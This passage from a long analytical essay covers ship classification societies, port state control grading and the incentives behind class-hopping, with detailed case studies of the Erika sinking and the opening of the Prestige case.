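The grades are therefore slow to reflect a decline. Paris MoU reports that inspectors attributed more serious deficiencies to certain societies in 2025. It calls this a measurable fall in quality, but the fall had not yet changed the overall pattern of grades.

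The Tokyo MOU uses the same formula. Its members carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025. Its report also gives the number of detentions that inspectors did not attribute to the classification society. The table gives some of its figures for 2023 to 2025, with the Paris grades for comparison.

| Society | Tokyo inspections | All detentions | Detentions attributed to the society | Tokyo grade | Paris grade |
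|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 22,513 | 592 (2.6%) | 29 (0.1%) | High | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 31,877 | 914 (2.9%) | 76 (0.2%) | High | High |
| Overseas Marine Certification Services | 2,876 | 246 (8.6%) | 38 (1.3%) | High | Medium |
| Polski Rejestr Statków | 264 | 16 (6.1%) | 5 (1.9%) | Medium | High |
| Union Bureau of Shipping | 651 | 108 (16.6%) | 27 (4.1%) | Low | Not listed |

Asia-Pacific ports detained ships certified by Overseas Marine Certification Services more than three times as often as ships certified by DNV, yet both certifiers have a high grade there. The grades could be fair if careless crews caused most of the faults. But they depend on thousands of judgements by inspectors about who was to blame, often made during a short visit.

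Both regions have decided to stop asking inspectors for that judgement. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out a method that takes effect on 6 July 2027. The inspector will record which statutory certificate a serious deficiency relates to, and the detention will count against the society that issued or endorsed that certificate. A society will get a high grade if its detention rate is below average, and a low grade if its rate is at least twice the average. The Tokyo MOU plans to adopt a matching method in January 2028.

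The new method will be harder to dispute, and large societies will lose their generous margin. It will also count some faults that arose after an honest survey. If such faults are equally common in every society's fleet, the comparison with the average should cancel most of them out. A society whose customers maintain their ships badly will look worse than the quality of its surveys warrants, although it could refuse those customers.

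A low grade has limited direct consequences. It adds one point to a ship's risk profile and rules out low-risk status, but the society can still issue certificates. Losing recognition is more serious. According to shipinspection.eu's *What are examples of unexpected factors that may trigger an additional inspection*, a ship can face an extra inspection if its certificates come from a society that used to be recognised. The tables are public, so an insurer can consult them before approving a society.

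### How well the society predicts detentions and accidents

The largest body of evidence here comes from Knapp's (2007) doctoral thesis, *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, which covers 183,819 port inspections, mostly from 1999 to 2004, and 11,701 ship accidents from 1993 to 2004. The inspections came from the Paris MOU region, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Indian Ocean, Australia and the United States. The Tokyo MOU declined to take part.

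Before any adjustment, a ship's classification society appears to matter a great deal. Ports detained ships classed by IACS members in 4.3 per cent of inspections and other ships in 15.1 per cent. The gap appeared in every region. In Australia the rates were 5.2 and 9.6 per cent, and in the rest of the Indian Ocean region they were 7.5 and 29.4 per cent.

Ships outside IACS may also be older or fly worse flags, which could explain part of the difference. Knapp therefore estimated each ship's probability of detention from its age, size, flag, society and owner's country, as well as the port and the deficiencies inspectors found, using a separate model for each type of ship. Most of the societies' effects then disappeared. For dry bulk carriers, none of the thirteen societies tested across regions had a statistically significant effect. Among tankers and container ships, one society in eight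 did, and among general cargo ships, five in fifteen did. Regions differed mainly in their ports and in how those ports treated particular deficiencies.

This does not show that societies are equally strict, because the model already controls for deficiencies. If a lax society overlooks a broken fire pump and a port detains the ship for it, the model attributes the detention to the pump, even though a stricter surveyor would have had it repaired. In the Paris region, inspectors found an average of 3.0 deficiencies on ships classed by IACS members and 6.1 on others.

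Knapp's result means the society's name adds little information once an inspector has been aboard. A port choosing which ship to board doesn't yet know what is wrong with it, so the name may still help. With controls for only age, type and flag, the society's effect would probably lie between the threefold raw gap and the near-zero result of the full model. Knapp concluded that the society was a valid factor for choosing ships, along with type, age, size, flag and past inspections.

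Mejia and colleagues studied 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2009, more than half of them in Australia. They excluded ships without deficiencies and compared the kinds of fault inspectors found on the rest. After controlling for age, flag, ship type, port and year, they found that faults in certificates and safety management made up a smaller share of the deficiencies on ships classed by the larger societies than on those classed by small ones.

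This finding and Knapp's finding that most societies had no separate effect can both be true. Knapp predicted whether a port would detain a ship, while Mejia and colleagues predicted which type of deficiency an inspector would record. A society could influence the type of deficiency without changing the chance of detention.

In both studies, inspection results depend heavily on the port. In Knapp's figures, the US Coast Guard detained ships in 1.4 per cent of inspections and the Paris members in 7.8 per cent, partly because different ships visit their ports. In the Indian Ocean study, a deficiency recorded in Australia was 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern safety and fire equipment than one recorded in the ports used for comparison, so the deficiencies inspectors find seem to depend partly on what they look for.

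Detention is also a poor proxy for accidents, which are what ports want to prevent. Mejia and colleagues point out that accident data vary in quality and that nobody can observe an accident that an inspection prevented. Knapp linked inspections to casualties and found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not on the probability of less serious ones.

### Judging societies by the ships they send to be inspected

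Ports use a society's grade to choose which ships to inspect, then use the results of those inspections to set its next grade. A low grade brings more of the society's ships to five points, so inspectors board them more often. The grade depends on detentions per inspection, so extra inspections alone do not lower it. But they fall mainly on the society's riskiest ships, and some of those ships now receive expanded inspections, which are likely to find more defects. Both effects could keep the grade low even after the society's surveyors improve.

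Selection can also bias the results against good societies. Their best ships qualify as low risk and may go three years without an inspection, so their weaker ships make up a larger share of the ships inspected. The formula corrects for neither bias, and it is unclear which is larger.

The commitment to inspect every visiting ship and the society's small weight in the risk profile both limit the problem. Port states could check more directly by inspecting some ships at random or by comparing each society's grade with its ships' accidents. The method due in 2027 does neither. It will remove the inspector's judgement about blame, but the risk profile will still determine how often each ship enters the data.

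## Why owners change classification society

An owner who objects to a repair that a classification society demands can move the ship to another society. Changing society to avoid repairs, strict surveys or inspections is called class-hopping. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, cited the *Transatlantic*, a small ship built in 1997, as an example of "class jumping" in the hope of more lenient treatment.

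Owners also change society for innocent reasons. The buyer of a second-hand ship may already use a different society for the rest of the fleet. A company that has grown through takeovers may want all its ships under one set of rules. A rival society may charge lower fees or have more surveyors in the ports where the ship trades. According to the American Bureau of Shipping, ships usually stay with one society for life, but many owners transfer on delivery or when the ship changes hands.

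In the paperwork, a hop looks much like an innocent transfer. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) calls the society the ship leaves the "losing" society and the one it joins the "gaining" society, whatever the owner's motive.

### When class-hopping pays

A hop makes financial sense for the owner when

R > T + I + P + C

Here R is the repair cost saved and T is the cost of the transfer. The terms I, P and C are the expected costs of harsher treatment by insurers, port states and charterers after the transfer.

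The transfer is usually cheap because societies compete for each other's customers. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises owners a "hassle-free" process. ABS charges only for the class surveys, and the ship can keep trading on its old certificate until the new one is ready. ABS checks older ships more strictly. An ABS surveyor inspects any ship over fifteen years old before the transfer starts, at no charge to the owner, and the ABS chief surveyor must approve ships over twenty years old and above 80,000 deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity.

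Under an IACS agreement, a member society must ensure that overdue surveys and repairs are completed before it accepts a ship from another member. An owner moving between members therefore saves the most by leaving before a strict surveyor finds a defect.

Suppose a twenty-year-old bulk carrier is approaching its special survey. Its present society would require $800,000 of new steel. Two other societies are more lenient and would require only $300,000, so moving to either would save $500,000. The ship's insurers approve one of the two and reject the other. The table compares the costs over the five years to the next special survey. All the figures are invented.

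| | Lenient society that insurers approve | Lenient society that insurers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Insurers: $80,000 a year more for cover elsewhere | Nothing | $400,000 |
| Ports: five extra inspections, each with an 8 per cent chance of a $60,000 detention | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Charterers: $100 a day less hire for 1,750 days | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| **Total cost of moving** | **$239,000** | **$639,000** |
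| **Owner's gain or loss after saving $500,000** | **$261,000 gain** | **$139,000 loss** |

An insurers' list of approved societies deters owners from using a society the insurers have rejected. But if insurers check only whether a society is approved, an owner can move to the most lenient one on the list without losing cover. London hull clauses let insurers refuse a change of society, but an insurer that only checks that the new society is on its list will agree to the change.

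The table leaves out the risk that the thin steel causes an accident, because the owner would bear so little of the cost. Suppose leaving the old plates adds a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million accident. The expected damage is $500,000, as much as the owner saved on steel. If insurance pays everything above a $200,000 deductible, the owner's expected share is only $2,000. Many owners also keep each ship in a separate company, which limits what victims can recover. The economist Vuillemey argues from statistical tests that avoiding responsibility is a dominant motive for such one-ship companies and for flags of convenience.

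Figures for the savings from poor maintenance are scarce. The best available come from the OECD's *Competitive Advantages Obtained by Some Shipowners as a Result of Non-Observance* (1996), which used industry data from the end of 1994 and called the figures indicative. A bulk carrier built in the late 1970s cost about $3,250 a day to run at the minimum safe standard, but an owner could keep it operating for $2,750. That saved $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which was 13 per cent of what most owners spent on running such a ship. For a newer product tanker, the saving was $650 a day, or 15 per cent.

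Being detained cost an owner far less than a year of running a ship badly saved. In the OECD's example, a detention of thirty and a half hours cost the owner of a similar bulk carrier $16,133 in lost hire and related expenses, plus about $4,500 for repairs. The lost hire equalled about 32 days of savings, so it would have taken more than eleven such detentions in a year to cancel out the year's savings. The comparison is less favourable to bad owners today because European ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

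Owners can save money by delaying a fix, even if they eventually make it. The OECD calculated the gain by multiplying the daily saving by the number of days before anyone enforced the rule, then subtracting the cost of the fix. A ship sailing two crew members short saved $100 a day. If it took 90 days for someone to notice and $1,500 to fly out replacements, the owner was still $7,500 ahead. A lenient classification society increases this gain by lengthening the delay.

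### What the society stands to lose

A society that considers passing a doubtful ship has its own sum to do. If it refuses, it may lose the client's fees. If it passes the ship and the ship sinks, it may lose its reputation and its recognition by governments, and it may have to pay damages. Leniency pays when

F > q × L

where F is the profit from keeping the client, q is the probability that passing the ship ends in a scandal and L is what the scandal would cost the society.

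Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society earns a profit of $10,000 a year from each ship, or $50,000 over a five-year survey cycle. Passing one bad ship carries a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that would cost the society $200 million, so the expected loss is $1 million, equal to the five-year profit from 20 ships. On average, the society would lose money by passing the ship to keep an owner with a smaller fleet. But an owner with 200 ships brings in $10 million over the same period, and if that owner threatens to move the whole fleet to another society, passing the bad ship becomes the profitable choice.

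A classification society's independence is safer with many small clients than with a few large ones, because no single owner can threaten it with a loss bigger than the one it risks by giving in. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) reflects the same concern. It bars a recognised organisation from depending substantially on one commercial enterprise for its revenue, and from surveying ships for an owner with whom it has business, personal or family links.

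A large owner's threat to change society is partly a bluff. At $40,000 a ship, moving 200 ships would cost $8 million, far more than the steel is worth. But the owner can easily have its next ten ships built to another society's rules, which requires no transfer.

A society's total revenue can also obscure pressure on its local offices. ABS has 220 offices in 70 countries, and some offices like these may get most of their work from a few local owners. A surveyor there could have a lot to lose by upsetting one of those owners, even if the lost fees would barely affect the society as a whole.

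The society's contract with the owner makes it harder for the society to resist pressure from the owner. The OECD noted that a society cannot board a ship without the owner's permission and needs to survey only the parts it is asked to survey. The strongest penalty it can impose is to withdraw class, which also ends its income from the ship.

Competition makes it more expensive for a classification society to be strict. If a rival will pass a ship that the strict society refuses, the strict society loses its $50,000 and the ship sails with the same thin steel. Refusal protects the public only if the other societies refuse too, or if insurers and ports reject the certificates of those that don't. Having many small clients doesn't help, because a thousand owners with one ship each can put as much pressure on a society as one owner with a thousand ships if they all want cheaper surveys and a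 rival offers them.

The strict society does gain something when the worst ships leave, because its record with port states improves and the next scandal is more likely to involve a competitor. In 1996 the OECD described a common perception that the market had already split into two tiers, with the leading societies in the upper one. The pressure is probably greatest within the upper tier, where insurers treat the societies as equals and an ordinary, cost-conscious owner can move between them without stigma.

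The European regulation aims for societies to compete "while providing equal levels of safety", which would leave price, speed and service to compete on. Common written standards help but can't remove a surveyor's discretion. For example, two surveyors applying the same corrosion limit can choose different plates to measure.

### Do ships in poor condition change society more often?

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011), which uses six years of port inspection data on 7,500 ships. Port states consider both flag and classification society when choosing ships to inspect, so Cariou and Wolff reasoned that an owner might change either one to avoid future inspections.

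A probit model estimates how a ship's characteristics affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Cariou and Wolff had two such outcomes, a change of flag and a change of society, so they used bivariate probit models, which estimate both together. In simplified form:

- The ship changes flag if *a·x* + *u* > 0.
- The ship changes society if *b·x* + *v* > 0.

The term *x* stands for the ship's known characteristics, such as its condition and any earlier changes of flag or society. The estimates *a* and *b* measure how strongly each characteristic affects each outcome. The terms *u* and *v* cover everything the researchers could not observe. The model allows *u* and *v* to be correlated because one unobserved event, such as a sale, can lead to a new flag and a new society at the same time.

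Cariou and Wolff found that ships were more likely to change flag and society if they were in relatively bad condition or had changed both before. One would expect this if owners of bad ships were repeatedly escaping inspection.

But the same pattern could appear even if no owner were avoiding a survey. *Vessel flag or owner change* (2017), by Cefor, the association of Nordic marine insurers, found that ships that changed owner had frequent claims both before and after the sale. Cefor suggests that some owners prefer replacing ships to maintaining them, so they sell ships in poor condition. If the buyer then moves such a ship to the society that classes the rest of the fleet, the data will show a poor ship changing society. Ships that dealers frequently buy and sell will also show repeated changes of society.

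A change of society looks the same in the data whether the owner chose to leave or a strict society refused to keep a bad owner. A yes-or-no variable for changing society also doesn't distinguish a move to a lenient society from a move to a strict one.

An owner's choice of classification society and a ship's inspections may also affect each other. Fan, Luo and Yin (2014) warn in *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections* that flag choice and inspections depend on each other, so studying either effect in isolation can give biased results. Similarly, a ship that joins a society with a low grade may face more inspections, which give inspectors more chances to record its faults.

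Research on flags suggests that owners have mixed motives. *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, by Luo, Fan and Li, examined the registrations of 48,477 ships. Operators from traditional maritime countries tended to move their high-quality ships to foreign flags, while operators from countries with open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, tended to move their low-quality ones. The choice of flag was also more sensitive to the one-off registration fee than to the annual charge. If owners think about class in the same way, cheap transfers may encourage more movement than low annual survey fees.

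The timing of a change can be better evidence of an owner's motive than the ship's condition. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* reports that 36 per cent of the ships placed under sanctions in 2025 have already changed flag, and that the average time to the first change has fallen from 85 days to 45. Ordinary sales are unlikely to explain such quick changes. A similar test for class-hopping would check whether ships that kept the same owner changed society unusually often in the months before a special survey, and whether they moved to societies with worse records.

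Many owners seem to repair their ships when inspectors find faults. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff) found that in Swedish data from 1996 to 2001, the number of reported deficiencies fell by 63 per cent at the next inspection. However, that figure comes from 874 repeated inspections, so it leaves out any ship whose owner responded by avoiding Swedish inspectors. Some of the fall may also be chance, since a ship with unusually many deficiencies at one inspection will tend to have fewer at the next.

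### Does reputation reward strict societies?

Defenders of private certification argue that competition also rewards strictness. A class certificate is valuable only if insurers, charterers and ports trust it. A society known for passing bad ships would lose that trust, and its better customers would leave before their own ships came under suspicion. On this view, a strict society can charge more because its certificate makes a ship easier to insure and charter.

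There is good evidence for one part of this argument, that a shipowner who leaves IACS members altogether has something to lose. Even without a rule requiring IACS class, the P&I clubs insured very few ships classed elsewhere. The OECD also reported that IACS members and some other societies were trying to improve their image by investigating deficiencies found by port inspectors that might be the society's fault. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which analyses monthly data from the Paris and Tokyo regions for 2010 to 2021, finds that class matters for detentions, along with flag and the type of deficiency. This fits the large gap between IACS members and other societies in Knapp's older data.

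Detention rates can't show whether the trusted societies are stricter or just attract better owners. An insurer deciding which ships to accept may not care, since the certificate is useful either way. But the difference matters for the claim that competition rewards strict surveys, because a society with careful customers could relax its surveys for years before its detention rate rose.

The evidence for competition among the trusted societies is much weaker. Insurers rarely charge less for a ship classed by the strictest of these societies, and the Paris MoU port authorities give all the largest ones the same high grade. The trusted societies also share a reputation through IACS, so one that relaxes its surveys slightly keeps the customers it gains, while every member bears the damage to that reputation.

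Charterers could reward strictness by paying more for ships classed by the best societies, and the large oil companies do inspect ships carefully before hiring them. But the OECD found that major charterers concentrated on fairly few owners and ships, which limited their effect on the rest of the industry. It also observed that commercial considerations often overrode safety, depending on the supply of and demand for ships. A charterer who urgently needs a ship has less reason to be selective about which society classed it. By the mid-1990s, charterers had come to doubt some certificates. Like the P&I clubs, they responded mostly by inspecting ships themselves, which did little to steer business to stricter societies.

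For reputation to deter leniency, someone also has to find out about it. Most ships with a few plates below the thickness limit don't sink, so a society that passes them looks no different from one that surveys properly. Bad surveys tend to become public only after a disaster. The tanker *Erika*, which four societies had classed at different times, broke up in 1999. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reported criticism that many shipping companies acted only when threatened with the loss of class and that class-hopping was too easy.

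## The Erika

The complaint that class-hopping was too easy implies that the *Erika*'s owner changed societies to escape a strict surveyor. The fullest evidence on this is in the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea. According to the French original, *Rapport d'enquête sur le naufrage de l'Erika*, the investigators had the complete file of the society that classed the ship when it sank. Their task was to prevent similar accidents, not to assign blame, so they covered the ship's steel much more fully than its owner's motives.

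### Four societies in 24 years

The Kasado Dock shipyard in Japan built the tanker in 1975, the second of eight similar ships. Over the next 24 years it had eight names, four managers and three open-registry flags (Panama, Liberia and Malta). Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (ClassNK) classed it until 1980, the American Bureau of Shipping until 1993, Bureau Veritas until June 1998 and the Italian society RINA from then on. All four were IACS members, so the tanker would always have met an insurer's requirement for IACS class.

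By 1999 the Erika belonged to a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian ones, and CPEM never established with certainty who owned those. The ship mostly carried heavy fuel oil and similar "black" products, which pollute badly but don't need clean, well-coated tanks. CPEM concluded that freight rates in this trade were too low to cover costs unless the owner cut maintenance drastically.

The ship's weak point was a pair of side tanks forward of the middle, No. 2 port and No. 2 starboard. They originally carried oil, which protects steel from rust. In 1990 the owner converted them to ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep an empty tanker stable. Their protective coating was almost gone by 1998, and hot cargo in the neighbouring tanks caused condensation that sped up the corrosion.

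### Refused by one society, in class with another

Bureau Veritas knew about the corrosion from the start. Its special survey in April 1993 found that important parts of the structure had already lost 10 per cent or more of their thickness. In April 1997, at Ravenna, it found the No. 2 tanks unacceptable. Losses in the tanks had reached 19 per cent, and the upper parts of five transverse frames (the steel ribs that run across the hull) needed replacing.

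Early in 1998 the owner asked RINA to inspect the ship for a possible transfer to its class. A RINA surveyor spent two days on board in February at Aliaga, Turkey, while the ship was handling cargo. The deck plating had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness and had holes near the bow. The No. 2 tanks had cracked frames, and their ladders were so corroded that the surveyor could hardly get in. The surveyor concluded that RINA should not class the ship without major repairs, although head office would make the final decision.

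The ship's Italian manager, Panship, then dropped a plan to move it to RINA during a dry-docking in March. The ship kept trading for about four months on its Bureau Veritas certificate, which was valid until 4 June, even though a surveyor from another IACS member had judged it unfit for class.

In May the owner asked for an extension. After a survey at Naples on 2 and 3 June, the ship received a provisional certificate, valid just long enough for it to sail empty to a repair yard at Bijela, in Montenegro. RINA took over as the ship's classification society on 24 June.

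### The repairs at Bijela

RINA carried out its special survey at the yard between 23 June and 15 August 1998. A contractor took about 7,000 thickness readings, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of this size. The average losses looked tolerable, at roughly 10 to 13 per cent of thickness in the bottom, sides and lengthwise bulkheads and 14 to 16 per cent in the deck.

The No. 2 tanks were worse. CPEM's figures for the upper parts of their frames can be compared with its lists of the 1997 and 1998 repairs.

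| Frame | Replaced at Ravenna, April 1997 | Thickness lost by June 1998 | Replaced at Bijela, summer 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | No | 25–26% | Both sides |
| 68 | Port side | 9% port, 24–27% starboard | Starboard side |
| 69 | Both sides | 9–11% | No |
| 70 | Both sides | 9–11% | Both sides |
| 71 | No | 23–27% | Both sides |
| 72 | No | 24–26% | Port side |
| 73 | No | 24–26% | Both sides |

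The frames renewed in 1997 were in much better condition than the others, but they were already about 10 per cent thinner than the original design. If the 1997 repair used steel of the original thickness, the frames had lost that much in only fourteen months, and at the same rate would lose more than 40 per cent in the five years between special surveys. CPEM does not make this calculation, and thinner replacement steel could also explain the figures. But if the rate is even roughly right, new steel in an uncoated tank could not safely go five years without a full survey.

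In all, the yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. A sister ship, the *Fenerbahce*, needed 185 tonnes in 1995 and another 650 at its special survey in 2000.

Some of the new steel was also too thin. The yard replaced several 16-millimetre deck plates with plates of 14 or 12 millimetres, apparently because it had nothing thicker. A sample cut from the wreck confirmed that at least one plate was 12 millimetres thick. The 14-millimetre plates were justified as falling within a 25 per cent tolerance, but that tolerance exists to allow for wear, and a new 12-millimetre plate leaves no room for any. CPEM considered the substitution contrary to normal repair practice.

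The yard tested its welds only for leaks, without X-rays or ultrasound. RINA's surveyor was not present throughout the work, and did not send the thickness readings to head office for technical analysis until September, after the ship had gone back into service. A special survey normally takes almost a year to plan, but the late transfer had not left enough time for that.

### The last survey

After a port detained another ship that Panship managed, Malta asked RINA to audit the company again. RINA found serious failings in Panship's safety management and, on 23 August 1999, recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate, but Malta did nothing. CPEM thought that a suspension might have changed what followed, since Panship would have had to rework its procedures.

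Only Malta could withdraw that certificate, but RINA still controlled the *Erika*'s class. The ship's annual survey was due between 15 May and 15 November. In August a RINA surveyor checked the engine and the inert gas system at Genoa, but not the ballast tanks. The hull survey began at Augusta, in Sicily, on 22 November, a week after the period had ended. Under IACS's present rules, that delay would have suspended the ship's class automatically.

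At Augusta the surveyor saw that the stiffeners under the deck of the No. 2 tanks had thinned, but did not measure them. RINA ordered new measurements there and in the foremost tank by January 2000, along with repairs. CPEM noted that an annual survey does not normally lead to such orders, which made them more worrying. Even so, The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions* reports that RINA restored the ship's full carrying capacity of 37,283 tonnes. The owner had earlier asked RINA to reduce it to 29,990 tonnes so that the ship could enter a restricted port.

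A contractor reportedly came aboard at the next port, Cartagena, but put off the measurements because some equipment was missing. Nobody came to take them at Corunna or Dunkirk. On 8 December the ship left Dunkirk for Italy with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

When the Erika sank, it held RINA's highest class, and its owner still had several weeks to take the measurements. A club with rules like the London P&I Club's could not have refused a claim over a missed deadline, because the owner had not missed one. The surveyor could have required the measurements before the ship sailed again, but instead set a condition of class with a later date, so the ship sailed into a winter storm with a full cargo before they were taken.

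### What ports and oil companies saw

Port inspectors boarded the ship eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice. In December 1997 Rotterdam held it for 24 hours over several faults, including a corroded bulkhead in the crew's quarters. In May 1998 inspectors at Stavanger, Norway, recorded eleven deficiencies, including hull corrosion, but let the ship go and asked other ports to give it priority for inspection. CPEM estimated the ship's target factor, the score that ports used to choose ships for inspection, at 40.

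The next inspection on CPEM's list took place a year later at Porto Torres, in Sardinia. The port recorded it as an "extended" inspection, but the inspector looked only at certificates and found nothing wrong. This result cancelled the Norwegian request and lowered the target factor, which was only 12 by the time the ship sank. On the same day as the Porto Torres inspection, a company paid by the shipowner inspected the ship for Malta. In November 1999 inspectors at Novorossiysk, in Russia, found unpainted freeboard marks and problems with the crew's safety equipment.

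None of these inspectors examined the ship's internal structure. They came while it was loading or unloading, when the tanks are very hard to enter. The ports therefore relied on certificates to judge the hull, although those certificates came from the societies whose work the ports were supposed to be checking.

Oil companies had a stronger reason to inspect the ship closely, since they were deciding whether to trust it with a cargo. Their inspectors went aboard seven times in its last year, often for ten hours or more. CPEM found the inspectors competent and conscientious, but they did not enter the ballast tanks either, relying instead on documents and what the ship's masters told them.

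The oil companies' inspections gave inconsistent results. In November 1998 Total's inspector described the ballast tank coating as poor. Two months later Shell's described it as more or less good. In November 1999 BP's inspector noted a 26 per cent loss of thickness in the No. 2 tanks and the master's report that rust was coming off the bulkheads in patches. BP refused to approve the ship until the owner corrected the deficiencies. Texaco had approved it three days earlier, and Exxon's approval took effect on 10 December, two days before the ship broke up.

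The masters had given an accurate warning, but they were not structural engineers and could not judge how much strength the ship had lost. Only the classification societies had both the access and the expertise to do that.

From September 1996 the large oil companies rarely hired the *Erika*, apart from Total, which chartered it four times in 1999. Shell would let it load at a Shell terminal but considered it too old to carry Shell's own cargo. Age was a crude test, but it worked better here than inspections that did not cover the tanks.

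### Did the owner flee a strict surveyor?

The timing of the owner's move from Bureau Veritas to RINA looks suspicious. The owner approached RINA less than a year after Bureau Veritas had found the ballast tanks unacceptable, and switched just as an expensive special survey fell due. When RINA's surveyor also objected, the owner postponed the transfer rather than repair the ship at once.

But an owner who only wanted a lenient surveyor had little reason to go back to RINA after February 1998. RINA's surveyor had just described the ship in worse terms than Bureau Veritas had, and the list of work for Bijela drew on both societies' findings. There is also a more ordinary explanation. The owner had little technical knowledge and changed society on the advice of Panship, an Italian company that had gone to RINA for its own safety certificate as soon as it was formed.

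The transfer saved the owner money, whatever its reason for moving, if Bureau Veritas would have required much more than 100 tonnes of new steel at the special survey. CPEM does not say what Bureau Veritas would have required. If it was not much more, the *Erika* is a poor example of class-hopping. The ship's earlier changes of society, in 1980 and 1993, don't settle the question because they came years before Bureau Veritas found the tanks unacceptable.

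There is better evidence that the societies lost some knowledge of the ship when it transferred between them. In November 1999 Exxon's inspector found that some of the drawings required for the transfer to RINA were still missing. CPEM later recommended that a society hand over its complete file when a ship moves to another society. The societies also did not share what they knew about the eight sister ships, most of which had suffered structural problems. MarineLink reports that RINA had not gathered this information before the Erika sank.

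Still, missing records can't explain why RINA accepted the ship. Its surveyor had seen the cracked frames, and its special survey had measured losses of more than a quarter in the No. 2 tanks. RINA knew enough to demand more extensive repairs and to reinspect those tanks early. The case against it rests mainly on how it used that knowledge, and much less on why the owner chose it.

### Why the ship broke in two

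At 12.40 on 11 December, the *Erika* began to lean to starboard in the Bay of Biscay. Oil had leaked from a central cargo tank into the No. 2 starboard ballast tank. The master sent a distress call at 14.08 but cancelled it after pumping out ballast to reduce the list. The crew found cracks and buckling in the deck above the damaged tank, and the master turned towards the French port of Donges. Early the next morning part of the ship's side tore away, and at about 08.20 the hull broke in two. French navy helicopters rescued all 26 crew.

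RINA published its own explanation of the loss in 2000, in a report prepared with two outside consultancies, according to Liability Risk and Insurance. The report argued that a crack had started low in the hull, below the waterline, that someone misjudged and mishandled it, and that it grew over the next 18 hours until the hull failed, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. RINA also concluded that it had "substantially complied" with the rules, according to The Motorship's *RINa clears itself*.

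CPEM agreed that the hull had failed in stages, but it thought the first break was inside the ship, in the corroded bulkhead between the cargo tank and the ballast tank. That break weakened the frames, and the ship's side then cracked. CPEM found no reason to blame the crew's handling of the ship. It calculated that moving ballast and cargo had reduced the bending load amidships from about 73 to 40 per cent of the permitted maximum, and that a different course or speed would have made little difference. It criticised the master for not following the ship's pollution emergency plan, and French authorities heard about the cracks only that evening. But it concluded that by then "nothing could have prevented the disaster".

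CPEM's calculations also help explain how such a weak ship could remain in class. Based on the 1998 measurements and repairs, the hull as a whole exceeded IACS's minimum strength by 5.5 per cent at deck level amidships and by 3.4 per cent near the No. 2 tanks. But these figures assume that every part is firmly attached to the next. In one example, a deck panel that should withstand 155 newtons per square millimetre would buckle at 43 if a single stiffener came loose. CPEM thought this unlikely for the recently repaired deck but applied the same reasoning to the bulkhead. Once the sea could reach both tanks, the load on the hull exceeded the permitted maximum by more than 60 per cent.

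RINA's account covers the ship's last day but does not explain why a crack formed in weather that was ordinary for the Bay of Biscay in winter. The head of Intertanko, the tanker owners' association, made much the same criticism at the time. ITIC's *Erika*, an insurer's account of the case, reports that experts appointed by the French courts also considered the loss to be the inevitable result of corrosion in the No. 2 tanks.

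CPEM's sequence of events is less certain than its view of the underlying cause. Most of the damaged section had disintegrated, so investigators could not examine the place where they believed the first break had occurred, and they accepted that their scenario was open to criticism. But the main flange of a stiffener recovered from the seabed, probably from a No. 2 tank, had lost an average of 28 per cent of its thickness, and half in places. That supports CPEM's conclusion that poor maintenance was the decisive factor.

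### The spill and the compensation

About 19,800 tonnes of oil, nearly two thirds of the cargo, spilled into the sea, according to IOPC Funds' *Incidents 2009* (2009). The oil polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast and particularly harmed fishing and tourism.

Under the international treaties, the ship's P&I club, Steamship Mutual, had to pay only the first $12.5 million or so. The 1992 Fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, paid the rest. Baird Maritime's *Global settlement reached over 'Erika' incident* reports that €184.7 million was available in total and that €129.7 million had been paid by the time of the settlement. The club's share was about €13 million, a tenth of the payments.

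Victims had to wait to learn how much they would receive. The Fund at first paid only part of each agreed loss, in case the claims exceeded the money available, and it raised its payments from 80 to 100 per cent only once the total was clearer. Many received much less than they had asked for. An interim count by the IOPC Funds covered 6,309 claims for a total of €165 million, which assessors had valued at €92 million.

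Steamship Mutual, RINA, Total and the Fund reached a global settlement, separate from the French criminal judgments over the spill. The last claim against the Fund, for €87,467, lapsed after ten years without activity in court, and IOPC Funds (2015) recorded the case as closed.

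## The Prestige, and whether certifiers and insurers can be made to pay

The tanker *Prestige* broke in two off Spain in November 2002, three years after the *Erika*. Both were old single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil. According to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004), the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed the *Prestige* from its completion in 1976 until it sank. Over the same 26 years the ship sailed under the flags of Panama, Liberia, Greece and the Bahamas. Because one leading society classed it throughout, the *Prestige* is a cleaner test of surveying than the *Erika*, which also raises questions about transfers between societies.

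### The tank that nobody had to enter

ABS carried out its last special survey of the Prestige at Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001. Most of the steel that needed replacing was in the No. 3 wing tanks, a pair of unpainted tanks along the ship's sides. The yard replaced the upper parts of the frames there and many of the lengthwise stiffeners. Some of the steel it removed was only five years old, because the ship had received new frames and stiffeners in the same tanks at its previous special survey in 1996.

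The tanks were clearly corroding fast, but nobody could calculate the rate, because neither ABS nor, as far as the Bahamas investigators knew, any other society required surveyors to record the thickness of the steel they removed. The ship's managers were worried enough to fit anodes, blocks of metal that corrode in place of the steel, but ABS renewed the ship's class without conditions.

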